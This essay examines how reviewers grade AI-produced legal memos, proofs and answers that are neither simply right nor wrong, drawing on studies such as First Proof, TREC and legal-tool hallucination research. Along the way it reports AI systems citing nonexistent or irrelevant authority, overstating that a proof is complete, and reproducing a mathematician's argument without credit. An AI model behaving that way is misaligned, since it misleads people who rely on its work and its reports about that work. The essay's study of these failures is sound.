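# How reviewers grade the acceptability of AI-produced work beyond right and wrong

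## What a verdict between right and wrong says

AI systems now write legal memos, mathematical proofs, software and medical notes. A reviewer, who may be a person or an AI model (an AI grader), decides whether the work is acceptable and gives it a category or score, called a verdict. Some verdicts are easy, such as whether a sum is correct. But much AI-produced work falls between right and wrong. It may reach the right answer through a faulty argument, or have defects that matter for one purpose and hardly at all for another.

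Suppose a memo correctly states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, the 1966 case about the warnings police give to suspects, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015). *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of AI tools for legal research by Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), uses this example. The study first grades whether an answer is correct. It then grades a correct answer as grounded if it cites law that supports the answer, ungrounded if it cites nothing, or misgrounded if it cites something that does not support the answer.

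They counted a misgrounded answer as a hallucination, the same label they gave to a false statement of law, because such errors are hard to catch. A reader has to open the cited case, read it, judge its authority and compare it with the sentence it is supposed to support. The label may look harsh for the *Miranda* memo, since the client at least learns the truth from it. They labeled an ungrounded answer only "incomplete", since it contains no false claim about any source.

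### Conclusion and support

Whether a conclusion is right is a separate question from whether its support is any good. In *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (Ritchie, 2025), the High Court in London dealt with a housing claim that cited five cases that did not exist. The claimant was a homeless man with serious kidney disease, and one of his grounds was that Haringey council had failed to consider his medical evidence. The judge called that submission "wholly logical, reasonable and fair in law", although the case cited for it was fake. Another ground, also supported by a fake case, stated that the Housing Act obliged the council to house the man while it reviewed its decision. The council's barrister replied that the Act says "may", and the claimant's barrister did not defend the "must". The council's side suggested that the claimant's barrister had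 used AI, but the judge made no finding on this.

| | Sound support | Unsound support |
|---|---|---|
| **Right conclusion** | The Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Obergefell* | The same statement, citing *Miranda*; the medical-evidence ground in *Ayinde* |
| **Wrong conclusion** | Strong evidence of guilt against a man who is in fact innocent | The "must" ground in *Ayinde*, with its invented case |

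The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* gives an example of how a case can fall in the bottom-left cell. A witness says the accused pulled the trigger, the bullet came from a gun he owned, and he had written an e-mail saying he would "get" the victim. Enough evidence of this kind makes guilt likely and warrants the conclusion, even though the man may not have done it.

From here on, "sound" describes work whose reasoning and evidence properly support its conclusion. Logicians use the word more strictly, for a valid argument with true premises, which cannot have a false conclusion. The bottom-left cell, for sound work with a wrong conclusion, is therefore empty for mathematical proofs. It is not empty for diagnoses or legal advice, and a reviewer needs it to distinguish a careless doctor from one who reasoned well but was still wrong. Magesh and colleagues had no such cell,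 because they scored how well an answer was supported only if it was correct.

The grid applies to one claim at a time, and most work contains many. The *Ayinde* pleading, for example, had four grounds. Every reviewer therefore needs a rule for reaching one verdict on many claims. Magesh and colleagues looked at the "key factual propositions" in an answer and counted a partial answer as correct if it contained nothing false. Some reviewers prefer to grade the whole work by how much repair it would need.

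### Two meanings of "acceptable but unsound"

Work is acceptable when it is good enough for a stated use, even if parts of it are unsound. It is acceptable but unsound when a reviewer accepts it despite flaws in its reasoning, evidence or construction. People use "acceptable but unsound" to describe two rather different situations.

Reviewers who give a verdict between right and wrong sometimes mean that the answer is right but the support is bad. The *Miranda* memo, in the top-right cell, is an example, and anyone who knows the correct answer can confirm this without asking what the memo is for. At other times they mean that the work has flaws, including some wrong conclusions, but is good enough for its use. A rough translation may get several sentences wrong and still be adequate for deciding whether a document deserves a proper translation. Nobody can check this second kind of verdict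 without knowing how the work will be used.

People sometimes mistake a right answer for proof that the work is usable. In *Ayinde*, the claimant's solicitors called the fake citations "cosmetic errors" and complained that the council had not refuted their legal arguments. Ritchie agreed that part of the argument was good but did not accept that this excused the document. The claimant had won his housing and kept an award of costs, but Ritchie cut the barrister's fee for the paperwork from £1,500 to £500 and halved her £2,000 fee for the hearing. He also ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

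A reviewer can err by passing work that is unsound by the standard the review is meant to apply (a false acceptance) or by failing work that is sound by that standard (a false rejection). Whether a verdict is an error therefore depends on the standard. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. When a user asked its tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case. That answer passes if the standard is that every link leads to a real document, but fails if the source has to support the claim. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet the looser standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

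### Accepting without believing

A reviewer can pass a piece of work without believing it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1992) distinguished belief from acceptance, which everyday speech conflates. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel it true when the question comes up. To accept it is to have "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it, which means using it as a premise for reasoning and acting in a given context, whether or not one feels it is true. In *The premising machine*, Frankish (2004) interprets this kind of acceptance as a commitment to a policy of action.

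People can choose to accept a proposition, but they can't simply choose to believe it. In *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, Alston gives the example of a defensive captain in American football who thinks the other side will most likely send the fullback up the middle. He doesn't feel sure, since nobody can be sure what a quarterback will do, but he lines up his players on that basis. Unlike Cohen, Alston thinks that believing a proposition also involves being ready to reason from it, so someone who is already certain of it gains nothing by accepting it as well. Both hold that a person can accept what they do not firmly believe, which is the point that matters for reviewing.

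A person can also believe a claim without accepting it. Cohen asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what its members believe or what they accept. A juror might be certain of guilt because of a newspaper story that the court has excluded, and still properly vote to acquit. A mathematician can be sure that a theorem is true and still reject a proof of it. It seems best to read a reviewer's verdict in the same way, as a statement of what the reviewer will let others build on. This reading is also practical for AI graders, because anyone can record which work a model passes without settling whether the model believes anything.

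Whether it is reasonable to accept a claim depends on how the claim will be used, but whether it is true does not. For example, whether the Housing Act obliges a council to provide a room has the same answer in a student essay as in a court filing. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another where it is also relevant. An engineer might take a beam's load from a rule of thumb when pricing a job but refuse to rely on the same figure in the final drawings. Her evidence about the beam has not changed, but an error in the drawings would do more harm. Some philosophers also bring the stakes into the account of belief itself, as Weatherson (2024) does in *Belief* by making special provision for high-stakes cases. Even on that view, higher stakes can change the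 reviewer's state of mind but not how much load the beam carries.

### Acceptable, relevant, sufficient

Scholars of informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language, have also disagreed about acceptability and truth. In the textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977), Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair required the premises of a good argument to be acceptable, relevant and sufficient. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, premises are acceptable if they are true or otherwise fit to use, relevant if they give the conclusion any support, and sufficient if they give it enough.

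The test helps identify exactly what is wrong with a piece of support. If the memo claims that *Miranda* established a right to same-sex marriage, its premise is false and therefore unacceptable. If it describes *Miranda* accurately, the premise is acceptable but irrelevant. If a memo rests a disputed point on a single trial court's ruling, its premise may be acceptable and relevant but insufficient.

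Acceptability also varies with the setting. The rules of haggling allow a buyer to bluff that he won't pay more than $300 for a lamp, but the same bluff would be unacceptable in an inquiry into the facts. In a courtroom, a true premise can be unacceptable because it breaks a rule of procedure.

In the textbook, Johnson and Blair had treated the falsity of a premise as a fault of substance, outside logic proper. Johnson (1998), in *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument*, later called abandoning the truth requirement a mistake. His best evidence was that their own test for relevance relied on truth, since it has the reader suppose that a premise is true and ask what this would mean for the truth of the conclusion. He admitted that he had not yet answered the objections to requiring truth. One quite strong objection is that an argument can still be good when one of its premises is barely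 false. For example, a plea for the environment that opens by saying every major city held New Year fireworks does not fail just because Tokyo and Madrid held none.

The three criteria are still in use, with amendments. Blair's *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* keeps them in "much-modified roles", and Hoffmann and Catrambone expand them to eight for the narrower task of identifying bad arguments. Johnson's reconsidered view seems right for a reviewer, who still has to ask what is true when grading for acceptability adds a question about use.

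### What the verdict is for

Confidence comes in degrees, but at some point a reviewer has to pass the work or fail it. Say the reviewer puts the probability that the work is sound at *p*. Let a false acceptance cost *A* and a false rejection cost *R*, and let correct verdicts cost nothing. Passing the work then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and failing it has an expected cost of *pR*. Passing is cheaper when

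*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally bad, the bar for passing work is a 50% chance that it is right. The bar rises to 90% if a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, and drops to 20% if a false rejection is four times as bad as a false acceptance. A reviewer who is 70% sure a memo is right should therefore pass it in the first and third cases and fail it in the second. Lenient grading amounts to setting a low bar, so it is a fault only where false acceptances are bad enough compared with false rejections.

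With advice, a false acceptance falls on whoever relies on it, as the lawyers in *Ayinde* found. A false rejection usually means that somebody does the research again, though a person who cannot afford a lawyer may end up with no answer. The balance between these costs can decide which tool looks better. When Magesh and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two legal tools. It was also accurate on 42% of the questions. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%, so it cannot have been accurate on as many as 40%. A lawyer who checks every citation might reasonably have preferred the first. One who checks nothing would have been safer with the second. (Both products date from an early generation of such tools.)

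Publishing tends to call for a high bar, because other people cite a published result and build on it, and a correction may never reach all of them. A wrongly rejected paper can still be sent to another journal. The case for a high bar is weaker when the result is urgent, as with a warning about a drug.

Merging code means adding a change to the shared version of a program. The harm from a bad merge depends on where the program runs and how easily the team can undo the change. In a prototype, someone reverts it and loses an hour, but in a payment system, customers may lose money before anyone reverts it. Wrongly rejecting a good change leads to another round of revision, which does little harm unless the change was meant to fix a security hole.

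A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Nobody acts on the individual answers, so a reviewer's errors matter through their effect on the total score. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are sound, and the reviewer wrongly passes 10 unsound answers and wrongly fails 10 sound ones. The score is 60, which is correct, although 20 of the verdicts are wrong. If the reviewer wrongly fails only 2 sound answers instead of 10, the number of wrong verdicts falls to 12, but the score rises to 68 and is less accurate.

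Developers also use verdicts to train models, rewarding output that passes. A false acceptance then does more harm than a single bad answer, because the reward makes the model more likely to produce similar flaws. A false rejection wastes a good example. This matters little when good examples are plentiful, but if the reviewer keeps failing the same unfamiliar but sound method, the model will learn to avoid it.

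## Grading by how much repair the work needs

The simplest method adds a middle grade between right and wrong. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* to assess an AI grader on calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine. The grader, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, transcribed students' handwriting, scored each answer and wrote feedback. More than twenty reviewers, ranging from graduate students to advanced high-school students, checked its evaluations of 3,851 answers and judged 79.79% fully correct, 9.55% acceptable and 10.67% incorrect.

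Yu and colleagues define "acceptable" for the transcriptions but not for the evaluations. A transcription was acceptable if it was completely correct or good enough to grade from. That definition can't apply unchanged to the evaluations, because perfect evaluations had a separate category. An "acceptable" evaluation might have the right score and a clumsy explanation, or a score that is off by half a point.

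The error rate depends on which categories count as errors. Yu and colleagues combine the top two categories in their summary, which leaves about 11% of the evaluations in error. A student who lost half a point might also count the middle category as errors, which raises the rate to about 20%. Besides misreading handwriting, the grader took points off valid methods that the marking scheme did not list and gave too much credit to explanations that followed the expected steps with faulty reasoning.

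The Ramanujan Challenge, a number theory contest, defined a middle grade for proofs that were neither correct nor seriously flawed. It ran in July and August 2026 and invited anyone to use AI to help prove ten formulas, two of which were open conjectures. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organizers graded the 228 submissions as Correct, Partial or Major Issues. A written proof was Correct if it contained every step the conclusion needs, except for steps that follow simply from standard methods. It was Partial if it made a meaningful step toward a proof, or if it had a gap that was not central to the whole. Anything worse was graded Major Issues.

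The organizers adapted the categories for entrants who used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Lean code was Correct if it compiled, stated the right problem and left nothing unproved. It was Partial if it assumed a known theorem without proving it, and had Major Issues if its definitions did not match the problem.

The verdict "partial" covers both a nearly complete proof with a small hole, which an expert might fill in an afternoon, and a correct proof of the easy part of a problem, which may make the hard part no easier. Someone who wants to know whether the problem is close to solved can't tell from the verdict, and would do better to ask how much work remains.

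### Four verdicts and a test

First Proof, a project led by four mathematicians, grades roughly on that basis. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the tests the project ran in May and June 2026. The ten problems came from mathematicians who had solved them but had not published their solutions, which were each at most eight pages long. Four AI systems attempted the problems, with 24 hours each and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The others were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work: ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus University), the Moonshot Harness (UCLA) and Momus (Princeton). ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's side, so there were 39 solutions to grade.

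First Proof recruited 30 expert reviewers, three for each problem, and brought them together at Harvard for two days. The editors hid the systems' identities behind animal names and assigned two or three reviewers to each solution, depending on how intricate it looked. Correctness counted most, but the reviewers also commented on originality, writing and citations. They could ask each other to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgments. Each reviewer chose from four verdicts, and the last column of the table shows how many solutions ended up with each.

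| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that someone can readily correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy, which needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The top two verdicts counted as a pass. ProofCouncil earned a pass on six problems, ChatGPT and UCLA's harness on five each, and Momus on one. Of these 17 passes, 12 were verdicts of minor revisions, so the results depend heavily on what counts as a minor revision.

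Some reviewers asked the editors where the boundaries between grades were. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors suggested that the reviewer imagine a mathematician who knows the field correcting it. If the reviewer would be confident enough in the result that there would be "no need to review their correction", the solution needs minor revisions. Otherwise it needs major ones.

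The size of a gap in a proof matters here only insofar as it affects how much work the repair would take. One reviewer found an unclear step in UCLA's solution to Problem 2, but the step followed immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks, and the solution passed. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 relied on a claim that it wrongly presented as a known fact. The reviewers thought the claim was probably true. They spent a long time on it and had some ideas for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work, and the solution failed.

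It makes sense to draw the line here because, if somebody has to review the correction, the first review has not established the result. For example, one reviewer thought ProofCouncil's approach to Problem 10 was correct but estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite the proof, and the verdict was major revisions.

The test doesn't specify how confident "so confident" is, so a reviewer who is content with 90% will pass some proofs that a colleague who wants 99% will fail. The grade also depends on what the reviewer knows, since a gap that looks routine to a specialist can look serious to someone from a neighboring field. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* described the threshold as "somewhat murky" and gave the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

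Reviewers also imagine an expert making the repair. A student who gets a proof with a minor gap from an AI system may be unable to fix the gap or even find it. A proof that passes this test may therefore still be unacceptable for the student's purposes.

The line between essentially flawless and minor revisions was also unclear. One reviewer asked for minor revisions to ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 while saying there were "essentially only expository concerns". ChatGPT's solution to Problem 6 was graded essentially flawless, although one of its reviewers called it "not well written". The ambiguity mattered little because both grades are passes.

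A scale based on repair can also be generous to incomplete answers. Problem 3 asked for which values of a probability *p* a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil showed that the inequality can fail for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. It proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* when *k* is at least 6, but left many smaller values open. All three reviewers recommended minor revisions because the results were correct and new. On the Ramanujan Challenge's scale, the same work might well have been graded Partial. The pass seems fair, because the people who set the problem had only a partial answer and suspected that a full one would be very hard. But a reader who sees only the verdict would probably assume that ProofCouncil had answered the whole question.

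### Correct but uncredited

The editors also told reviewers not to grade a comprehensible and mathematically correct solution below minor revisions, "however bad the exposition or citations". Problem 2 shows the effect of this rule most clearly.

The problem came from Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University. In 2025 he published a proof that a strip of paper must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, the loop made by giving the strip a half twist and joining its ends. For First Proof he posed a variant with a different kind of map, so that nobody could just quote his theorem. An AI system would have to find its own proof, or recognize that his paper was relevant and translate its argument to the new setting.

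Three of the systems adapted the argument in Schwartz's paper. ProofCouncil's solution followed the paper line by line in places, even using terms such as "T-patterns" and the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected such a submission immediately. UCLA's solution used the same labels and cited two earlier authors on the subject but not Schwartz. One reviewer, apparently Schwartz, found it "pretty shocking that mine is not" among the papers cited. ChatGPT's solution closely followed Schwartz in its first half but cited him only as background to its second, and it credited another result to the wrong person. The editors graded all three solutions as needing minor revisions. Momus openly relied on Schwartz's theorem, but the theorem does not apply to the maps in the problem, and the editors rejected that solution.

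The minimum verdict is defensible in a test of whether AI systems can prove things, because the three solutions did prove the result and a "reject" would have suggested otherwise. The minimum also fits with grading by how much repair the work needs. The reviewers of ChatGPT's solution decided not to lower its verdict for incorrect attribution because the references would be easy to fix using their comments.

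But the effort a repair takes is a poor measure of how serious the fault is. Adding a reference to Schwartz takes a minute, yet Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organizers, told Scientific American about the missing citations, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." The repair is also easy only for somebody who knows that Schwartz's paper exists. A mathematician from another field could publish ProofCouncil's proof in good faith and learn of the paper only when someone complains.

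Reviewers recommended minor revisions for different kinds of flaws. On Problem 1, the solutions from UCLA and ChatGPT received this verdict because of missing citations, and the reviewers had no complaint about the mathematics. UCLA's solution to Problem 7 also received it, although its reviewers agreed that it would not meet publication standards. The solution was correct but far too long, and it used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Other reviewers chose the same verdict because they had found a mathematical error. Abouzaid and colleagues seem to have noticed this mix, because their chart of the recommendations splits each minor-revisions mark to show whether the objection was to the citations or to the mathematics.

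The minimum grade does not apply to a solution whose proof depends on a bad citation, because citing a theorem that does not exist leaves a gap in the proof, while failing to credit a source does not. ChatGPT's answers to Problems 4 and 5, for example, each used a false citation in place of the hardest step, and both failed.

### From several reports to one verdict

Each solution had two or three reports. The editors read them and decided on a single verdict, without averaging the recommendations or counting votes. They published their reasoning along with the reports.

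The editors' decision was usually easy because the reviewers agreed. On ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1, one reviewer wanted minor revisions and another found it essentially flawless, and the editors chose minor revisions. On its solution to Problem 8, the reviewers debated between major revisions and rejection, and the editors chose rejection. The editors took the harsher verdict both times, but two cases are too few to establish a policy, and neither choice affected whether the solution passed.

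If the two reviewers had disagreed about whether the work passed, the disagreement would have been harder to resolve because there would have been no majority. An editor would need either a rule or their own judgment. Always taking the harsher verdict would reduce false acceptances but increase false rejections, and always taking the kinder one would do the opposite. Whether the editor uses a rule or judgment, publishing the reports helps because readers who disagree with the decision can see what it was based on.

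The single verdict left out some information about the failures. On Problem 4, ProofCouncil made progress beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. On Problem 5, ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but it contained a serious error that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating. Both attempts got the same verdict, although the second is much more dangerous to a reader who trusts it. Leaving a problem blank did not earn a pass either, so submitting a flawed attempt carried no extra penalty.

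### Negative scores and the option to decline

For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof adopted a new grading scheme in which reviewers separately score correctness, exposition (how clearly the solution is written) and attribution (whether it credits the existing work it relies on) (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). Scores can be negative, which First Proof (2026) said was meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. The results chart groups average scores by color, from above 0.6 down to −0.6 or below.

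Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade five systems on ten new problems. First Proof announced how many problems three of the systems had solved.

| System | Main model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (used directly) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

The other two were MerLean, from an academic team, and Siege, an Anthropic harness that left some problems unanswered. Humanize ran on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and every solution it submitted had major errors. First Proof said that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That implies ProofCouncil solved seven in June, one more than the published verdicts show. The extra one may be Problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved without the technical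 fault.

When should a system decline? Suppose that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and no answer scores zero, and that the system has a probability *q* of being right. Answering then has an expected score of *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. This is above zero when *q* is more than 1/2, so the system should answer if it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer costs *c* points instead of 1, the system should answer when

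*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

This rule has the same form as the earlier one for when a reviewer should pass a piece of work, except that the system now decides about its own work. The threshold is 75% at *c* = 3 and disappears at *c* = 0, which was roughly the position in June.

Scores between the extremes change the chance of being right that a system needs to break even. Suppose a system estimates that its proof has a 40% chance of being right (scoring 1), a 40% chance of having a serious gap (scoring −0.5), and a 20% chance of being worthless (scoring −1). Its expected score is 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, so it breaks even with a 40% chance of being right, rather than the 50% it would need if the only scores were 1 and −1.

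The incentive also depends on which number people look at. Suppose one system answers five of ten problems and gets three right and two wrong, for a total of 1. Another answers all ten and gets four right and six wrong, for a total of −2. The more cautious system has the higher total but fewer correct answers. First Proof's press release led with the number correct, and a developer who cares about that number should never let its system decline a problem, since a blank can't add to it.

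A penalty of 1 looks mild for many real uses. Someone who builds on a false theorem can lose months, which is worse than getting no answer. Wrong proofs also take up reviewers' time, and Williams described grading AI solutions as "kind of a painful, thankless task". But a heavy penalty would discourage attempts like ProofCouncil's failed one at Problem 4, which mathematicians may still find useful. A system could avoid that penalty if it could label a partial result as partial and have reviewers grade it that way.

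To decline well, a system must also estimate its chances of success. The June solutions were uneven in this respect. Several included an admission that they were incomplete, but Momus's solution to Problem 9 opened with one and then continued for much of its length as if the proof were complete.

### One verdict or separate scores

Separate scores give a clearer picture of AI mathematics. Reviewers found seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten October solutions correct, but only four of the ten had adequate citations, so at least three correct proofs were inadequately cited. Under the June rules, those proofs would have passed, possibly with the same verdict as a well-cited proof containing a small error. ProofCouncil had nine correct solutions and seven with adequate citations. About a third of its solutions got negative average scores, which First Proof described as a sign of weak exposition.

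Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can look at correctness alone. An author who plans to publish its proof also has to care about attribution, and a lecturer who wants to teach from the proof will care most about exposition.

The three qualities partly overlap, however. One reviewer of UCLA's solution to Problem 6 in June thought it essentially flawless technically but "quite difficult to check line-by-line". ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 9 listed the right references at the end but didn't cite them in the text, which made its correctness harder to check. Bad writing can therefore lower a reviewer's confidence that a proof is right, or hide an error and make the correctness score too high.

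Averaging scores can also hide disagreement. If one reviewer gives a proof 1 and another gives it −1, the average is zero, the same as if both had thought the proof middling. If declining to answer also counts as zero, an unanswered problem looks the same too. First Proof's results chart avoids that confusion by marking Siege's unanswered problems with dashed outlines, but readers still have to check the individual reports to see whether the reviewers disagreed.

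Adding separate scores together is even riskier. On one of Yu and colleagues' calculus quizzes, a student had to find the local maximum values of *x*/(*x*² + 9). The student got the derivative wrong, found only one of the two critical points, did not show that it was a maximum and never gave the maximum value. The teaching assistant, who had only a few score levels to choose from, gave the answer 2 points. The AI grader added up partial credit for each criterion and gave it 5. Yu and colleagues consider both scores defensible, but a sum of partial credits can make an answer look better than it is, because the parts that earned points may not together solve the problem.

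Adding up First Proof's three scores would have the same effect. If each score ran from −1 to 1, a false proof with excellent prose and perfect references would total 1, while a correct proof with terrible prose and no references would total −1. Adding the scores would also change when a system should answer. If weak writing and citations reliably lowered its total by half a point, it would need a 75% chance of being right, instead of 50%, for its expected total to reach zero.

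Single labels also make it easy to compare unlike results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that their own system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems of First Proof's second batch. For nine, an AI verifier had accepted a full solution, and the tenth was a partial answer to Problem 3. They note that this differs from validation by experts. Their platform for sharing such work separately records facts such as whether a model accepted the argument, whether a computer checked a formal proof and whether the formal statement matches the original problem. A flawless formal proof can still prove the wrong statement, and a single "verified" label would not reveal this.

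For a benchmark, separate scores seem clearly better, because nobody has to act on each solution and readers can combine the scores as they need. A journal editor or someone about to use a result must reach one verdict, so the rule for combining the scores should be explicit. First Proof's floor was at least explicit, since it put correctness first and no other flaw could fail a correct and comprehensible solution. A journal could instead require minimum scores on both correctness and attribution, so that strength in one could not make up for weakness in the other. Under that rule, the three Möbius solutions would have failed in June, and each could have passed once it properly credited Schwartz.

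## Right conclusions with unsound support

In 1999 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology added a question-answering contest to TREC, its Text REtrieval Conference. Teams entered programs that searched a large collection of documents for answers to short factual questions, such as how many calories a Big Mac contains. Each program had to name a supporting document with every answer. In the first year, judges marked answers only as correct or incorrect. A year later they added a verdict for correct answers with bad support.

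TREC's *Question Answering Collections* calls an answer unsupported if it is right but the document cited for it "does not allow one to recognize that it is a correct response". For example, a program's answer that Franz Kafka was born in Prague would be unsupported if the program cited an article about the city's trams that doesn't mention where he was born.

The organizers published two scores for each program. The strict score counted unsupported answers as wrong, and the lenient score counted them as correct. A program could give up to five answers in order of preference, and its score on a question was 1 divided by the position of its first correct answer. If it gave "Prague" with the tram article first and "Prague" with a biography second, it scored 1 on the lenient count and 1/2 on the strict one. The gap between a program's average lenient and strict scores showed how much of its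 lenient score came from unsupported answers.

According to a TREC slide on the 2000 contest, the judges also accepted a wrong answer if the cited document supported it. If a newspaper misreported Kafka's birthplace as Vienna, a program could pass by answering "Vienna" and citing the newspaper. The rule is reasonable for a contest in finding answers in documents, but it would not suit a biographer.

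By 2004 there were four verdicts, which *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2004) defines as follows. The examples are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | Where was Kafka born? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Exactly the right answer, and the document supports it | "Prague", with a biography |
| Not exact | Right and supported, but the answer has something extra or missing | "Prague law student", with a biography |
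| Not supported | Right, but the document does not support it | "Prague", with the tram article |
| Incorrect | Wrong, or not an answer to the question asked | "Budapest" |

Two people judged every answer independently, and a third decided when they disagreed. Only the top verdict counted toward a program's accuracy, which made the main score strict. The best program got 77% of the 230 factual questions right.

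Anyone could test a new program after the contest by automatically comparing its answers with a list of accepted wordings. But TREC warns that this method can't detect unsupported answers, so it is always lenient. The same is true of any benchmark that checks only whether the final answer matches a key.

### Legal answers and their citations

TREC's programs had to name a document every time, but a legal research tool can answer without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues therefore labeled an answer misgrounded if its citation failed to support it and ungrounded if it had no citation. Their study, published in a journal in 2025, put 202 questions to three commercial tools in the spring of 2024. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice, 70 depended on the place or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an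 opinion. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not choose the ones that made the tools look bad, and graded every answer by hand.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

An answer is accurate if it is both correct and grounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or a correct answer with no citation. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain a false claim or a bad citation.

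The hallucination column counts both false statements of the law and true statements with irrelevant citations. Westlaw's tool made the first kind of error when it cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held. Because the column combines the two, a lawyer can't tell from the rate how often a tool was right for a bad reason.

To test the labels, a fourth reviewer regraded 48 of the answers using only the written instructions and agreed with the original verdict on 85.4% of them. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.77. That is good agreement for a task this complicated, but it covers only the three outcomes in the table. If one reviewer thought an answer was false and another thought it was true but misgrounded, both would have recorded a hallucination and counted as agreeing.

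*AI on Trial*, a summary of the study by Stanford's AI institute (HAI), suggests that citing a real case that doesn't support the claim may be worse than inventing one. A lawyer can tell that a case is invented just by searching for it.

The percentages are out of date. LLRX, an online journal for law librarians, advised in *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reading the study with caution because it appears to describe older versions of the products. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) adds that newer generations of models have fairly consistently hallucinated less. The labels remain useful because a better tool can still cite the wrong case.

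### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

TREC's judges marked a program's answer incorrect if it was about the wrong thing, such as the Taj Mahal casino when the question was about the Taj Mahal. Mathematicians had the same difficulty when they tried AI on the problems of Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of unsolved conjectures when he died.

Thomas Bloom keeps an online database of these problems. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran an AI agent called Aletheia, built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then listed there as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they graded the results. Aletheia's own checker narrowed the 700 responses to 212 potentially correct ones. Mathematicians then reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and marked the other 12 ambiguous, in some cases because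 the question was open-ended.

| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, and an answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So 63 solutions were technically correct, but only 13 were of any use to someone who wanted Erdős's question answered.

A valid proof can be worthless if the problem was copied incorrectly. For example, a problem might ask whether every large number is a sum of *distinct* entries from a given list of whole numbers. If someone leaves out "distinct" when copying it into a database, and the list contains 1, the problem becomes trivial because any number is a sum of enough 1s. A proof of this would have no gap and would pass a computer check, but it would give no information about the original problem.

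Some of the 50 solutions exploited errors of this kind, either in the database or in Erdős's own writing. More often the trouble came from technical terms with several accepted meanings. "Convolution", for example, can mean combining the values of two functions at numbers that add up to *n* or that multiply to *n*. Bloom's site includes an explanation of its conventions, but nobody had given it to Aletheia.

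Some problems were non-trivial even when read literally. Aletheia correctly solved one of these, problem 75, as worded in the database, which matched a paper by Erdős. Outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated his own problem in that paper. It seems unfair to call this a failure of reasoning, because the proof is sound and its conclusion is true. The mistake is taking that conclusion as the answer to the problem Erdős intended.

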